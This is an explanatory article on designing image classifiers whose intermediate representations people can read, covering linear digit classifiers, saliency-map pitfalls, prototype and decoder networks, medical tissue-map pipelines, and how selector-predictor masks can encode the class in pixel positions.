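# Image classifiers with intermediate representations that people can read

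## What it takes to read a classifier's intermediate representation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "3" for a scanned digit or "mud turtle" for a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in these steps, called weights. The result partway through the series is called an intermediate representation. Some researchers build classifiers whose intermediate representations a person can look at and understand.

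The first stage of a classifier, *f*, turns the image *x* into an intermediate representation *r* = *f*(*x*), and the second stage, *g*, computes the answer *y* = *g*(*r*). A network with many layers can be split at many points, and designers of readable classifiers usually choose one near the end. Then *f* is a large network, called the backbone, and *g* is a small last step that gives each class a score, called its logit. The class with the highest logit is the answer.

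In an ordinary network *r* is too big to read. CLIP is one of six networks that *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested on people. It divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch, or 150,528 in total, as many as the colour photograph itself contains. The internal states of language models are also long lists of raw numbers, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls them "opaque to a human reader" for that reason.

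The size of CLIP's intermediate representation is only one reason it is hard to read. CLIP is a vision transformer, a type of network in which every image patch exchanges information with every other patch at each layer, so a number stored for the top left corner can depend on the bottom right. A single number also often has more than one meaning. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a unit in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

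Researchers now disagree about how common such units are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes the worst cases to fixable design faults. He retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, on the same data with ordinary architectural improvements. He and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable units in the original model's last layer, but he now finds 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easily interpretable. If he is right, working out what units mean is a smaller obstacle than most of the field supposed. A reader would still face a great many units at once and not know which part of the image had activated each one.

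### A classifier small enough to look at

The smallest useful example hardly counts as a network. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers from 0 to 1 (full ink). A linear classifier has 784 weights for each digit. To score the digit 3 it multiplies every pixel by its weight and adds up the products:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄

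Here *b* is a fixed offset and *s* is the logit. The classifier computes a logit for each of the ten digits, using different weights for each, and predicts the digit with the highest logit. The natural intermediate representation is the set of products before they are summed, *r*₁ = *w*₁*x*₁ and so on. Each pixel has one product, which is the amount by which that pixel raises or lowers the logit.

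*Interpretability in ML*, an online overview of the subject, prints 24 weights from a classifier of this kind. Twelve are exactly zero, the largest in magnitude is about −0.08, and a reader learns nothing from the list. When all 784 weights for a digit are put back into rows of 28 and coloured by sign, they form a picture. The weights for 0 form a rough ring around an empty middle, and the weights for 3 follow the curves of a 3.

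This is a real gain, but it does not give the kind of reason a person would. Suppose somebody asks why the classifier labelled a drawing 3 and not 8. The true answer is the difference between each pixel's weights for 3 and for 8, multiplied by the ink at that pixel and summed over every inked pixel, often more than a hundred. Single weights are also hard to interpret, because neighbouring pixels tend to carry ink together. Training can move weight from one to the next and leave the sums almost unchanged, so a particular weight of −0.08 may reflect an accident of training more than any fact about threes. A person would say that a 3 has two bowls open on the left, but no pixel corresponds to that.

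### Explaining afterwards

Most work on explaining classifiers does not change *r*. It produces post-hoc explanations, which a separate method constructs after training and the model did not use to make its decision. For images, these are usually heatmaps that show how much each place counts for a class. One simple method takes the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score for 3 would rise if that pixel got a little brighter. For the linear classifier, that derivative is the weight *w*ᵢ and is the same for every drawing, so the heatmap shows exactly the weights the model uses. A deep network gives a different heatmap for each drawing of a 3, and each heatmap describes the network only for tiny changes around that drawing.

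Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against relying on such methods in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and its reader does not know which ones. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can use different factors to reach them. If a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce its predictions from race. The second model would then cite a factor that the first never used.

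Her complaint about heatmaps is different, because a derivative is a true fact about the network but gives little information. She shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence.

Heatmaps can also look right when they have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, summarised in *Interpretability in ML*, compared heatmaps from several methods with the output of a plain edge detector, which has no access to the classifier, and found them hard to tell apart. The paper then tested whether the heatmaps changed when the network's weights were scrambled or the network was trained on shuffled labels. The simple derivative passed and Guided BackProp failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*,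 by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), gathers similar results, in which several families of methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want to keep post-hoc methods but test each finding against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do. That would catch many false findings, but it would not close Rudin's gap between the explanation and the model.

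Reading *r* directly closes that gap, because *r* is what the model used. Designing a network to be readable also attracts interest because completely explaining a finished one is such a large undertaking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had long worked to fully understand networks' mechanisms, has substantially shifted its priorities toward work that can help safety within about 18 months.

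### What *r* has to be like

A designer who wants a readable *r* can ask for several properties, and they are easy to run together.

One requirement is that *r* should lie in the input's own space, meaning that it is itself an image or assigns a value to each place in the input image. People are already good at looking at images, and they can see which part of the scene a value belongs to without looking it up. The digit classifier's weights became legible only when they were put back on the pixel grid. But an image does not guarantee an explanation of the decision. If *r* is the unchanged input image and *g* is the entire network, anyone can view *r*, but they learn nothing about the decision from it.

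Locality of dependence means that each element of *r* has a small receptive field that is known in advance. The receptive field is the region of the input that can affect the element, so changing anything outside it leaves the element's value the same. In the digit classifier the region is one pixel, since changing the other 783 does not affect *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Without locality of dependence, a value displayed at some place may not be about that place. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a classifier of photographs built around this property. Each of its features depends only on a small patch, which makes it straightforward to work out how each part of an image influences the result.

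Locality of dependence differs from focal activation, which means that a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. Across their six networks, Colin and colleagues found that people understood features better where the activations were more focal. But focal activation does not show what caused the response. A feature in a vision transformer may respond only on a bird's beak and still depend on the water behind the bird, so painting out the water may remove the response. The digit classifier has the opposite combination, since each product depends on a single pixel but the products for one drawing extend along the whole pen stroke.

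Sparsity means that few elements are non-zero, which makes a representation easier for readers to hold in memory. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The term is ambiguous because the elements can be pixels, active features or weights. Sparsity of pixels means that most of a displayed picture is blank. Sparsity of active features means that few features respond to a given image, regardless of where in the image they respond. Sparsity of weights means that the last step connects each class to few features, whether or not those features are active on the given image.

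A model can use only a few features for each patch of an image and still produce thousands of activations across the whole image. Colin and colleagues re-expressed each patch's numbers with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that describes a long list of numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For CLIP, the dictionary has 7,680 features, and at most 38 may be active in a patch. With 196 patches, a photograph can have up to 7,448 activations, though many will repeat the same feature. *Take 5*, a paper on telling apart closely related classes, limits the last layer instead. It argues that people can follow a decision only if very few features enter it, which calls for sparse weights, and that the model should have few features in total, so that people can feasibly interpret all of them. Neither limit restricts how much of the image a feature depends on.

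A classifier is faithful by construction if its final decision comes only from the displayed representation, so two images with the same *r* must get the same *y*. The digit classifier passes this test because each logit is the sum of the displayed products and a fixed offset. A network with a side channel from *x* to *y* fails, however attractive its display. The definition does not require that a person can follow *g*, so a classifier that displays the unchanged input image as *r* can also meet it. A sum or a short list of comparisons is a much safer *g* than another deep network. The definition also allows encoding, in which *r* carries information about the answer in a form that its reader does not see or expect. For example, training can produce a mask that keeps only one pixel of the image, whose position reveals the class.

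The last property is meaning, which is the hardest to define and to do without. An element means something to people if they can recognise what it responds to and predict where it will respond next. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on designing models to be readable, warns that a representation can have all the structural properties and still lack meaning. Even when few units are active, each may respond to unrelated things. A unit may also respond to only one thing, but that thing may be arbitrary and of no interest to anyone.

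*Interpretability in ML* illustrates the difference with two decision trees, which classify MNIST digits through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first tree uses five measurements with everyday names: average brightness, amount of outline, number of corners, width and height. One of its rules, which is easy to understand, is to predict 1 if the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide. This tree classifies 33% of its training examples correctly with three tests per digit, and about 50% with ten. The second tree tests only the brightness of single pixels and reaches 50% with three tests, but its choice of pixels makes no sense to a reader. It still meets every requirement in this list except meaning, because its tests concern places in the image, each test depends on one pixel, each decision uses only three tests, and nothing else affects the answer.

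### Whether one definition can serve

Rudin recommends sparse models for tables of data with named columns, such as age or number of past arrests, because each column means something by itself. But for computer vision, she writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". She does not argue the point at length, but the second tree is an example of the problem, since its three pixels are easy to remember but explain nothing.

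The objection is stronger against scattered pixels than against connected ones. If we blank out everything in a photograph except a bird's head, most of the pixels are zero, yet a person can recognize the head immediately. Readers count parts rather than pixels, and one part may contain a thousand pixels.

Rudin concludes that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and that researchers have to define it for each application and then build the definition into the model. For photographs of animals, she starts from how people explain their identifications to each other. An expert points to parts of the image and says why each one matters, so she wants a network that reasons about parts in the same way and decides by that reasoning alone. Other tasks, even within vision, may need other definitions. This is sensible advice for designers, but it makes classifiers harder to compare. If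 one classifier shows its user a map and another shows stored examples, each can meet its own definition, and the only way to tell which is easier to read is to have people use both for a task.

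## Representations that are pictures: decoded prototypes and tissue maps

The strictest way to put *r* in the input's own space is to make it a picture. Some designers let the network compute in its own numerical code and add a decoder, a network trained to turn that code into images. Others train the first stage to label each part of the input with categories that people chose, such as "retina" or "fluid", and give the second stage only the resulting map. Anyone can look at either kind of picture, but the reason for believing that it shows what the model used is different for each.

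### Fifteen decoded digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a classifier that labels a digit by comparing it with stored examples, called prototypes. An encoder *e* compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST drawing into a code of 40 numbers, and a decoder *d* turns a code back into a drawing. Together they form an autoencoder. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers that training adjusts like any other weights. To classify a drawing, it computes the squared distance between the drawing's code and each prototype *p*ⱼ:

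*δ*ⱼ = ‖*e*(*x*) − *p*ⱼ‖²

It then computes ten logits, one for each digit, as weighted sums of the 15 distances, with a different set of weights for each digit. A prototype has the same form as a code, so the decoder can turn it into a picture. Most of the 15 pictures look like ordinary handwriting, including three 6s with differently shaped loops and two 3s with different curves. For any input drawing, *r* is the list of 15 distances, and a reader can see from the pictures what each distance is measured from.

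Training minimises a loss with four terms:

*L* = *E* + 0.05*R* + 0.05*R*₁ + 0.05*R*₂

*E* is the usual penalty for wrong answers, the average −log probability that the network gives to the correct digit. It does not make the code readable, since *E* could be low even if the code discarded everything about a drawing except which digit it is.

*R* is the average squared difference between a drawing and its reconstruction, ‖*d*(*e*(*x*)) − *x*‖². Minimizing *R* makes the code keep enough detail to redraw the digit and trains the decoder that later draws the prototypes.

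*R*₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest code of a training drawing. Without it, a prototype could end up anywhere among the possible codes, including regions where the decoder had no training examples.

*R*₂ is the average squared distance from a training drawing's code to the nearest prototype. It spreads the prototypes out so that every drawing has one nearby. In practice, both searches cover only the current batch of 250 drawings, because searching all 55,000 at every step would take too long.

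Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on computer-rendered cars, where the task is to name the viewing angle. Without *R*₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real cars. Without *R*₂, some prototypes were nearly identical, and the set no longer represented the full range of images.

Using prototypes reduced accuracy very little. On MNIST the network classified 99.22% of the test drawings correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity, a difference of one drawing in 10,000. On the cars the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, also a difference of one image, in a test set of 154. These images are small and simple, and a decoder has to reproduce much more detail in photographs.

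A person can follow a decision by Li and colleagues' network with the pictures and the table of 150 weights, but not with the pictures alone. Li and colleagues print the distances for one drawing of a 6. The three stored 6s are the nearest prototypes, at 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, and the others lie between 0.70 and 1.69. The weights from the stored 6s to the class 6 are all close to −11, so being near a 6 never adds to the logit for 6 and only keeps the deduction small. Multiplying the printed distances by the printed weights shows that the three 6s take about 9 points off that logit, while the other twelve prototypes add about 34, which leaves roughly 24. The runner-up is 0, with about 10, and it would have won if the drawing's distance from the stored 0 had not taken 18 points off its logit. The network therefore decides largely by elimination rather than by resemblance to a stored 6.

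A prototype's picture can mislead readers who don't also see its weights. One prototype looks like a 2, but distance from it counts more heavily against 7 and 8 than against 2. Li and colleagues point out that hiding the shape's tail turns it into a 7, and joining two of its ends turns it into an 8. That is plausible, but few readers would have guessed it from the picture.

The classifier compares codes and does not use the decoded pictures. Li and colleagues trust the pictures because the reconstruction error is low, averaging 4.22 per training drawing, or about 0.07 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 1. That is good evidence that the decoder draws the codes of real digits correctly, and *R*₁ keeps the prototypes close to such codes. It is weaker evidence that the distances between codes match how similar the drawings look to a person. *R* pushes different drawings towards different codes,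 but no term requires similar drawings to have similar codes, so two 6s that look alike could lie far apart. Each distance also depends on the whole drawing, and the display does not show which stroke made it large. Later prototype networks store parts of images for this reason.

### Decoding a hidden state

A decoder can also draw the intermediate states of a network that was not designed around prototypes. It is hard to know whether such drawings are right, so *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses a task where they can be checked, the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, and fixed rules determine the next board from the current one. The network receives a starting board and predicts the board several steps later. An encoder turns the starting board into a hidden state, a recurrent layer (the same layer applied repeatedly)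 updates that state, and a decoder turns the last state into the predicted board. Training rewards only the final prediction. After training, Wichers and colleagues fed the earlier hidden states to the decoder and compared the pictures with the true intermediate boards.

They count a decoded picture as a match if at least 95% of its cells agree with a true intermediate board. The first picture to match a given board earns 1 point, and each further match to that board earns half a point. The score is the total divided by the number of intermediate hidden states or the number of intermediate boards, whichever is smaller. They scored only networks that had reached 99% training accuracy on the final board.

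| Steps in the game and in the network | Autoencoder training | Same layer at every step | Networks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | no | yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | yes | no | 20 | 0.40 |

In autoencoder training, the encoder and decoder also had to reproduce the starting board with no recurrent steps between them. This encourages the network to use the same format for its hidden states at every step. Without autoencoder training, the score fell to 0.56, although the networks predicted the final board just as well. Their decoders had been trained only on final states. An earlier state may encode the correct board in a different format, or something other than a board, and the decoder will still turn it into a picture. Wichers and colleagues could identify the bad pictures because they had the true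 boards, which a user with a harder problem would not have.

They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell decoded pictures from real boards and the decoder learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. This rewards the decoder for making pictures that look like boards, whether or not they are the right boards. It often helped anyway. For networks that had two steps to compute three steps of the game, the mean score rose from 0.15 to 0.71. The danger is that wrong pictures, which otherwise tend to look wrong, will look like real boards, and viewers will lose their best warning sign.

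Separate evidence indicates that these networks worked through the intermediate boards. In a group of 15 networks, the decoded second board reached 98% accuracy an average of about 5,500 training steps before the final board did, and the third board about 2,800 steps before. But the method failed on a larger network trained on chess. Even where it succeeds, the next layer receives the hidden state and not the picture, so the design does not guarantee that the picture is faithful.

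### Drawing a concept with a generator

For photographs, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, produce the pictures with a generator, a network already trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. Their system, VisCoIN, adds a small network to a standard pretrained classifier to convert the classifier's hidden layers into activations for 256 concepts, or 64 in the version for faces. The system learns these concepts during training, without people naming them. The logit for each class is a weighted sum of the activations, so the decision depends only on the concepts.

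A separate branch converts the activations into the generator's input, and the generator reconstructs the photograph. To see what a concept means, a user multiplies its activation by up to four and looks at what changes in the picture. Increasing one concept enlarges a bird's red eye. Increasing another gives a face both a squint and a beard, so the pictures can also show that a concept mixes more than one feature.

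VisCoIN identifies 200 species of bird with 79.44% accuracy, against 80.56% for the original classifier. When Parekh and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts for each photograph, accuracy fell to 59.28%, and with 64 it was 76.25%. A reader who wanted the whole reason for a label would therefore have to inspect dozens of concepts.

Two of their tests check whether the pictures show what the model used. In one, they gave the classifier its own redrawn birds, and accuracy fell from 79.44% to 58%. Some of that loss may come from quirks of generated images, but the drawings evidently leave out some of what the classifier used. In the other, they switched off the concepts that contributed most to a decision, redrew the bird and measured how far the probability of the predicted species fell. The median fall was 0.146, but only 0.001 when they left out a training term that favors redrawn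 pictures that get the same label as the photograph. Without that term, the drawings matched the photographs more closely pixel by pixel, but removing the important concepts changed almost nothing in them that affected the classifier. A decoder trained only for likeness can therefore produce good pictures that show little of what the decision was based on.

The pictures can also show details that play no part in the decision. In the main bird experiments, the generator receives some extra numbers that serve only to improve the likeness. If the generator cannot draw a feature, a concept that responds to that feature may be impossible to visualise.

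### Diagnosing from a map of tissues

In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) built a system whose second stage receives only a tissue map produced by the first. The team, from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, worked with optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected infrared light to make three-dimensional scans of the retina. The first network performs segmentation, giving each point of a scan one of 15 labels that cover healthy anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. Ophthalmologists had labelled about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans by hand, which took about as much work as labelling 21 scans completely.

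The second network receives the label map and recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. It also gives probabilities for ten diagnoses. It was trained on maps that the first network produced for 14,884 scans after the first network's own training was finished. The correct diagnoses therefore never influenced how the first network drew its maps, so training did not reward it for encoding hidden hints about them.

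Some regions of a scan are ambiguous even to experts. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of each network, ran every classifier on every map and averaged the 25 predictions. A clinician can compare the five maps to see where they differ.

The main test used scans from 997 new patients. The correct referral came from each patient's later records, including the final diagnosis. Eight clinicians, four retina specialists and four optometrists, judged the same scans. The system was wrong for 5.5% of patients. Working from the scan alone, the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, and the gap between them and the system could be due to chance. The other six clinicians did significantly worse than the system. When the clinicians also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five performed about as well as the system and three remained significantly worse.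 The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as their second stage to predict the referral directly from the scan. It was also wrong for 5.5% of patients, so basing every decision on the map did not measurably increase errors.

The map made the system much easier to repair when the scanner changed. On 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The first network had wrongly labelled the new device's rendering of the tissue as additional retinal layers, and its five maps differed strongly from one another. A clinician could have noticed the failure, because the maps were visibly wrong. De Fauw and colleagues added 152 partly labelled scans from the new device and retrained only the first network, and the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients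 out of 116. Five specialists who also had the patients' notes made two to four errors each. The second network needed no retraining because a map of fluid and retina means the same thing whichever machine made the scan.

This is faithful by construction in the sense defined earlier, but the second stage is itself a deep network, so a clinician can check the map but can't tell from it how the network reached "urgent". The map also largely lacks locality of dependence. The first network uses nine neighbouring slices to label the middle one, and the receptive field of each point in that slice is effectively all nine. A spot's "fluid" label may therefore depend partly on tissue far across the retina.

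### How much of the decision passes through the map

Kopriva, Sitnik and colleagues (2026) closed the first of these gaps in *Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* by replacing the second network with a pixel count. Their network labels every pixel of a stained tissue image as background or one of three liver cancers, and the cancer with the most pixels is the diagnosis. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without the cancer in question, was 0.975, 0.950 and 1.000 for the three types. On 19 samples taken during surgery and not used in training, it was 0.947, which corresponds to 18 correct. The training set had only 170 images, so these figures are uncertain.

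A count of pixels is easy to follow, but the labels here are the diagnoses themselves, so the map shows where the network found a cancer without showing what about the cells led it to that conclusion. The labels in the eye-scan map are tissues, so a finding such as "there is fluid under the retina" can serve as a reason for an urgent referral.

A system called AIM-MASH comes close to scoring liver biopsies from its tissue map alone. Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, trained networks to mark fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring on biopsy slides. A second network groups the marked pixels into clusters and computes disease scores from them. The system's agreement with a panel of expert pathologists ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, slightly better than the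 average pathologist's 0.59 to 0.69. Pathologists can inspect the marks as a coloured overlay. The second network uses the position and shape of each cluster, but also the average and spread of the first network's logits there, which the overlay doesn't show. Two biopsies with identical overlays could therefore get different scores.

According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a validation with more than 1,400 biopsies found that scoring with help from AIM-MASH was more accurate than manual scoring for inflammation and swollen cells, and no worse for fat and scarring. That comparison does not show how much the overlay itself contributed.

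In other recent systems, the decision depends less directly on the map. The brain-scan classifier in *FedTumor-IoMT* (2026) multiplies its hidden features by a predicted map of the tumour. The map scales these features up or down, but they still carry the information used to classify the scan. The eye-scan classifier in *SAIL* (2026) first learns to draw the layers of the retina, then trains further to classify from a mixture of hidden features. No term in the second stage's training objective requires it to keep representing the layers.

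*Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* (2025) also uses segmentation to explain a standard cancer classifier. It alters one kind of object in the image at a time and measures how much worse the classifier does. This explanation is post hoc, although its pictures can look much like those from a system that diagnoses from the segmentation map.

### What a map discards and what it lets through

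A label map greatly simplifies a scan and sometimes removes useful information. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* compared ways of segmenting eye scans before classifying them. Marking the layer boundaries on the scan worked better than replacing each layer with a flat colour, which discarded the detail inside it. De Fauw and colleagues found no such loss, possibly because their labels include many signs of disease. However, their map allows only one label per point, and they suggest that disorders such as glaucoma may need several labels or continuous measurements.

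A map can also retain information unintentionally. Researchers had used maps of the eye's blood vessels in place of colour photographs partly because they believed the maps removed differences in pigmentation. In *Not Color Blind*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) studied such maps from 245 premature babies and trained networks to predict from them whether the parents had reported the baby as Black or White. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.995 per baby from the maps and 1.000 from the colour photographs.

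Much of this information was invisible to people. The maps are grey images in which each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, represents the probability that the pixel belongs to a vessel. When Coyner and colleagues deleted every pixel brighter than 10, the maps looked completely black, but networks still scored at least 0.945. Turning every remaining pixel fully white, or thinning each vessel to a line one pixel wide, did not remove the signal either. Coyner and colleagues could not say whether the babies' vessels really differ or whether the segmentation network draws them differently in darker eyes.

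This encoding arose without any training pressure, since nobody had trained the segmentation network to record race. Training both stages together creates that pressure, which matters most for classifiers that work from a masked image. De Fauw and colleagues avoid it by training the stages separately. Their second network also receives one definite label per point, so faint grey values cannot reach it. Coyner's thinned vessels suggest that shape alone can still carry more information than a reader would expect. A model that decides from the map alone can use only what is in the map, but a person looking at the map may not notice the same things.

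### Human labels and learned decoders

Pictures from a learned decoder have to be checked against evidence outside the pictures themselves. Li and colleagues could use the reconstruction error, Wichers and colleagues could compare the pictures with the true boards, and Parekh and colleagues could run the classifier on the redrawn birds. Each check covers only the cases tested, and the chess network shows that success on one task may not carry over to another.

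The eye-scan system is designed so that its decision must use the tissue map, and the ophthalmologists' labels give the map's colours their meaning. To test whether fluid affected a referral, someone can therefore repaint it on the map as healthy retina, rerun the second network and see whether the referral changes. Repainting a decoded prototype would not change the classification, because the picture is not an input to the classifier.

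The experts' guarantee is only as reliable as their agreement with each other. The four pathologists who labelled the liver cancers for Kopriva and colleagues had agreement scores between 0.69 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and a label needed the support of only two of them. Labelling also takes a lot of work (AIM-MASH required 103,579 annotations from 59 pathologists), and people have to know in advance what is worth labelling. A decoder doesn't require them to know this, and it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. All the car prototypes that Li and colleagues decoded came out in the same average colour, because the network had learned to ignore colour, which does not help to tell which way a car is facing.

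## Classifying from a masked image

De Fauw and colleagues could train their two stages separately because ophthalmologists had labelled the tissues by hand. Most image collections give only a class for each picture, which is enough to train what *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) calls a selector-predictor model. One network, the selector, chooses some of the pixels, a mask hides the rest, and a second network, the predictor, classifies what remains. The two networks learn together from the class labels, so nobody has to show the selector which pixels to choose.

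The masked image looks close to an ideal *r*. It is a picture in the input's coordinates, with few visible pixels. The predictor receives only this image, so the model is faithful by construction. But the visible pixels may not be the evidence for the answer at all, even though a reader would naturally assume they are.

### The training objective

For an MNIST drawing, the selector's output is a list *s* of 784 ones and zeros. The masking function *m* combines the drawing *x* with this list to make the predictor's input:

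*m*(*x*, *s*)ⱼ = *x*ⱼ if *s*ⱼ = 1

*m*(*x*, *s*)ⱼ = [hidden] if *s*ⱼ = 0

The [hidden] mark is a value that no real pixel has, so the predictor's input distinguishes a hidden pixel from a blank one. The predictor gives the correct digit *y* a probability *q*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *s*)). Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as high as possible, averaged over the drawings:

log *q*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *s*)) − *λR*(*s*)

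The logarithm is 0 when the predictor assigns probability 1 to the correct digit and negative otherwise. *R*(*s*) grows with the number of visible pixels, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Raising *λ* makes the masks sparser but usually lowers accuracy.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) fits two popular methods into this form. INVASE computes a probability of showing each pixel, draws the mask at random from those probabilities, and uses the number of visible pixels as *R*. L2X replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of *k* visible pixels, where the user picks *k*. It also hides pixels by multiplying them by zero instead of marking them. When methods of this kind learn from the correct labels, the selector and predictor together are a classifier. They can also explain an existing model if they learn from that model's predictions instead.

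### One pixel is enough

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST with *k* = 1, so the predictor received only one pixel of each image. It classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network that received all 784 pixels.

The selector sees the whole drawing of a handwritten digit before it chooses what to show, so the position of a single visible pixel can reveal the digit even though the pixel's brightness does not. Suppose we number ten pixels along the top edge from 0 to 9. Given a drawing of a 3, the selector recognises the digit and shows only pixel 3, which is blank. The predictor receives this pixel and 783 marks for the hidden pixels, and it answers 3 because of where the visible pixel is. This would work with any ten pixels in the picture, whatever their brightness.

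Such a code emerges without being programmed because the predictor learns from whatever masks the selector produces, and because the code scores higher on the objective. If the predictor always assigns probability 1 to the correct class, the code scores −*λ* for each drawing. A selector that instead shows 50 pixels of the pen stroke scores at best −50*λ*.

(L2X makes the code slightly harder to use. Because it multiplies by zero, a visible blank pixel looks the same as a hidden one, so the selector has to find its ten positions among pixels with ink.)

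This is a pure case of encoding. The model is still faithful by construction, but the predictor uses only the pixel's position, not the content that a reader looks at.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the objective itself favours such a code. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the image fully determines the class, that there are at least as many pixels as classes, and that every additional visible pixel raises the penalty. A jointly trained selector and predictor that maximise the objective then show at most one pixel of any image. To identify one of *K* classes, the selector needs *K* different masks. An image with *D* pixels has *D* masks that show exactly one pixel, so MNIST offers 784 such masks for ten classes. Some code with one visible pixel therefore reaches the highest possible accuracy, and any solution that shows more pixels incurs a higher penalty without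 improving accuracy.

A similar argument applies to images whose class is uncertain. The selector can use different masks to represent different sets of probabilities, such as 80% for a 3 and 20% for an 8. If it may show two pixels, an MNIST image has more than 300,000 possible masks, which is enough to encode small differences in confidence without using any pixel's value.

Camburu describes the same danger in text classifiers. In her example, the selector shows only the word "very" whenever a film review contains "very good", and the predictor has learned to give "very" the top score. The word "good" was crucial, but the reader never sees it. As a quick check, she proposes feeding the selected words back through the whole model. If the prediction changes, the selection was not sufficient. In her example it does, because a review consisting only of "very" gets a neutral score.

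However, the check will not detect every code. In the ten-pixel example, a selector given a drawing with only pixel 3 visible might show pixel 3 again. The prediction would stay the same, and the model would pass the check.

Masks can also mislead by showing too much. Camburu imagines a model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a favourable review. If the selector shows "bottle" along with real praise, the reader will attribute the prediction to the praise and miss the model's reliance on "bottle". The penalty discourages unnecessary selections but doesn't rule them out.

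### Features that decide which others matter

Joint training can also hide a feature whose only role is to determine which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, which is a sign of heart damage when it is found in the blood. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level means that images of the heart are the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. A selector can show the heart images when the level is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, without showing the troponin level itself. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which images are visible.

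Their Lemma 2 makes this precise for decisions that follow a tree, where some features determine the branch and a different set of features at the end of each branch determines the answer. Each set identifies its own branch, so the predictor does just as well when the selector hides the features that determine the branch, and the model avoids the penalty for showing them.

Jethani and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with eleven numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh number determined which of the others the label depended on, so a correct explanation always had to include the eleventh. Across three such datasets, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

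*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the problem doesn't depend on separate sets of features. Suppose only the sign of a number matters. The selector can show the number when it is positive and hide it when it is negative, and the predictor can learn that "hidden" means "negative". If both signs are equally common, the model can leave the number out of half its explanations without losing accuracy, even though every prediction depends on that number. In the paper's runs on data of this kind, INVASE showed the deciding number about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. INVASE missed very little else, and found at least 99.8% of the relevant features when Ellinson and colleagues corrected this error by hand.

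A bird's overall build might narrow down the possible species and determine whether the beak or the wing bars distinguish those that remain. A mask that shows only the beak would then leave out the reasoning based on build, even though the beak was also evidence.

### Predictors trained on random masks

A code works only if the predictor has learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose training the predictor on masks that contain no information about the class. Each pixel stays visible with probability one half, whatever the image shows, so the predictor can improve only by using the values of the visible pixels. With perfect training, it would learn the true probability of each digit given any set of visible pixels.

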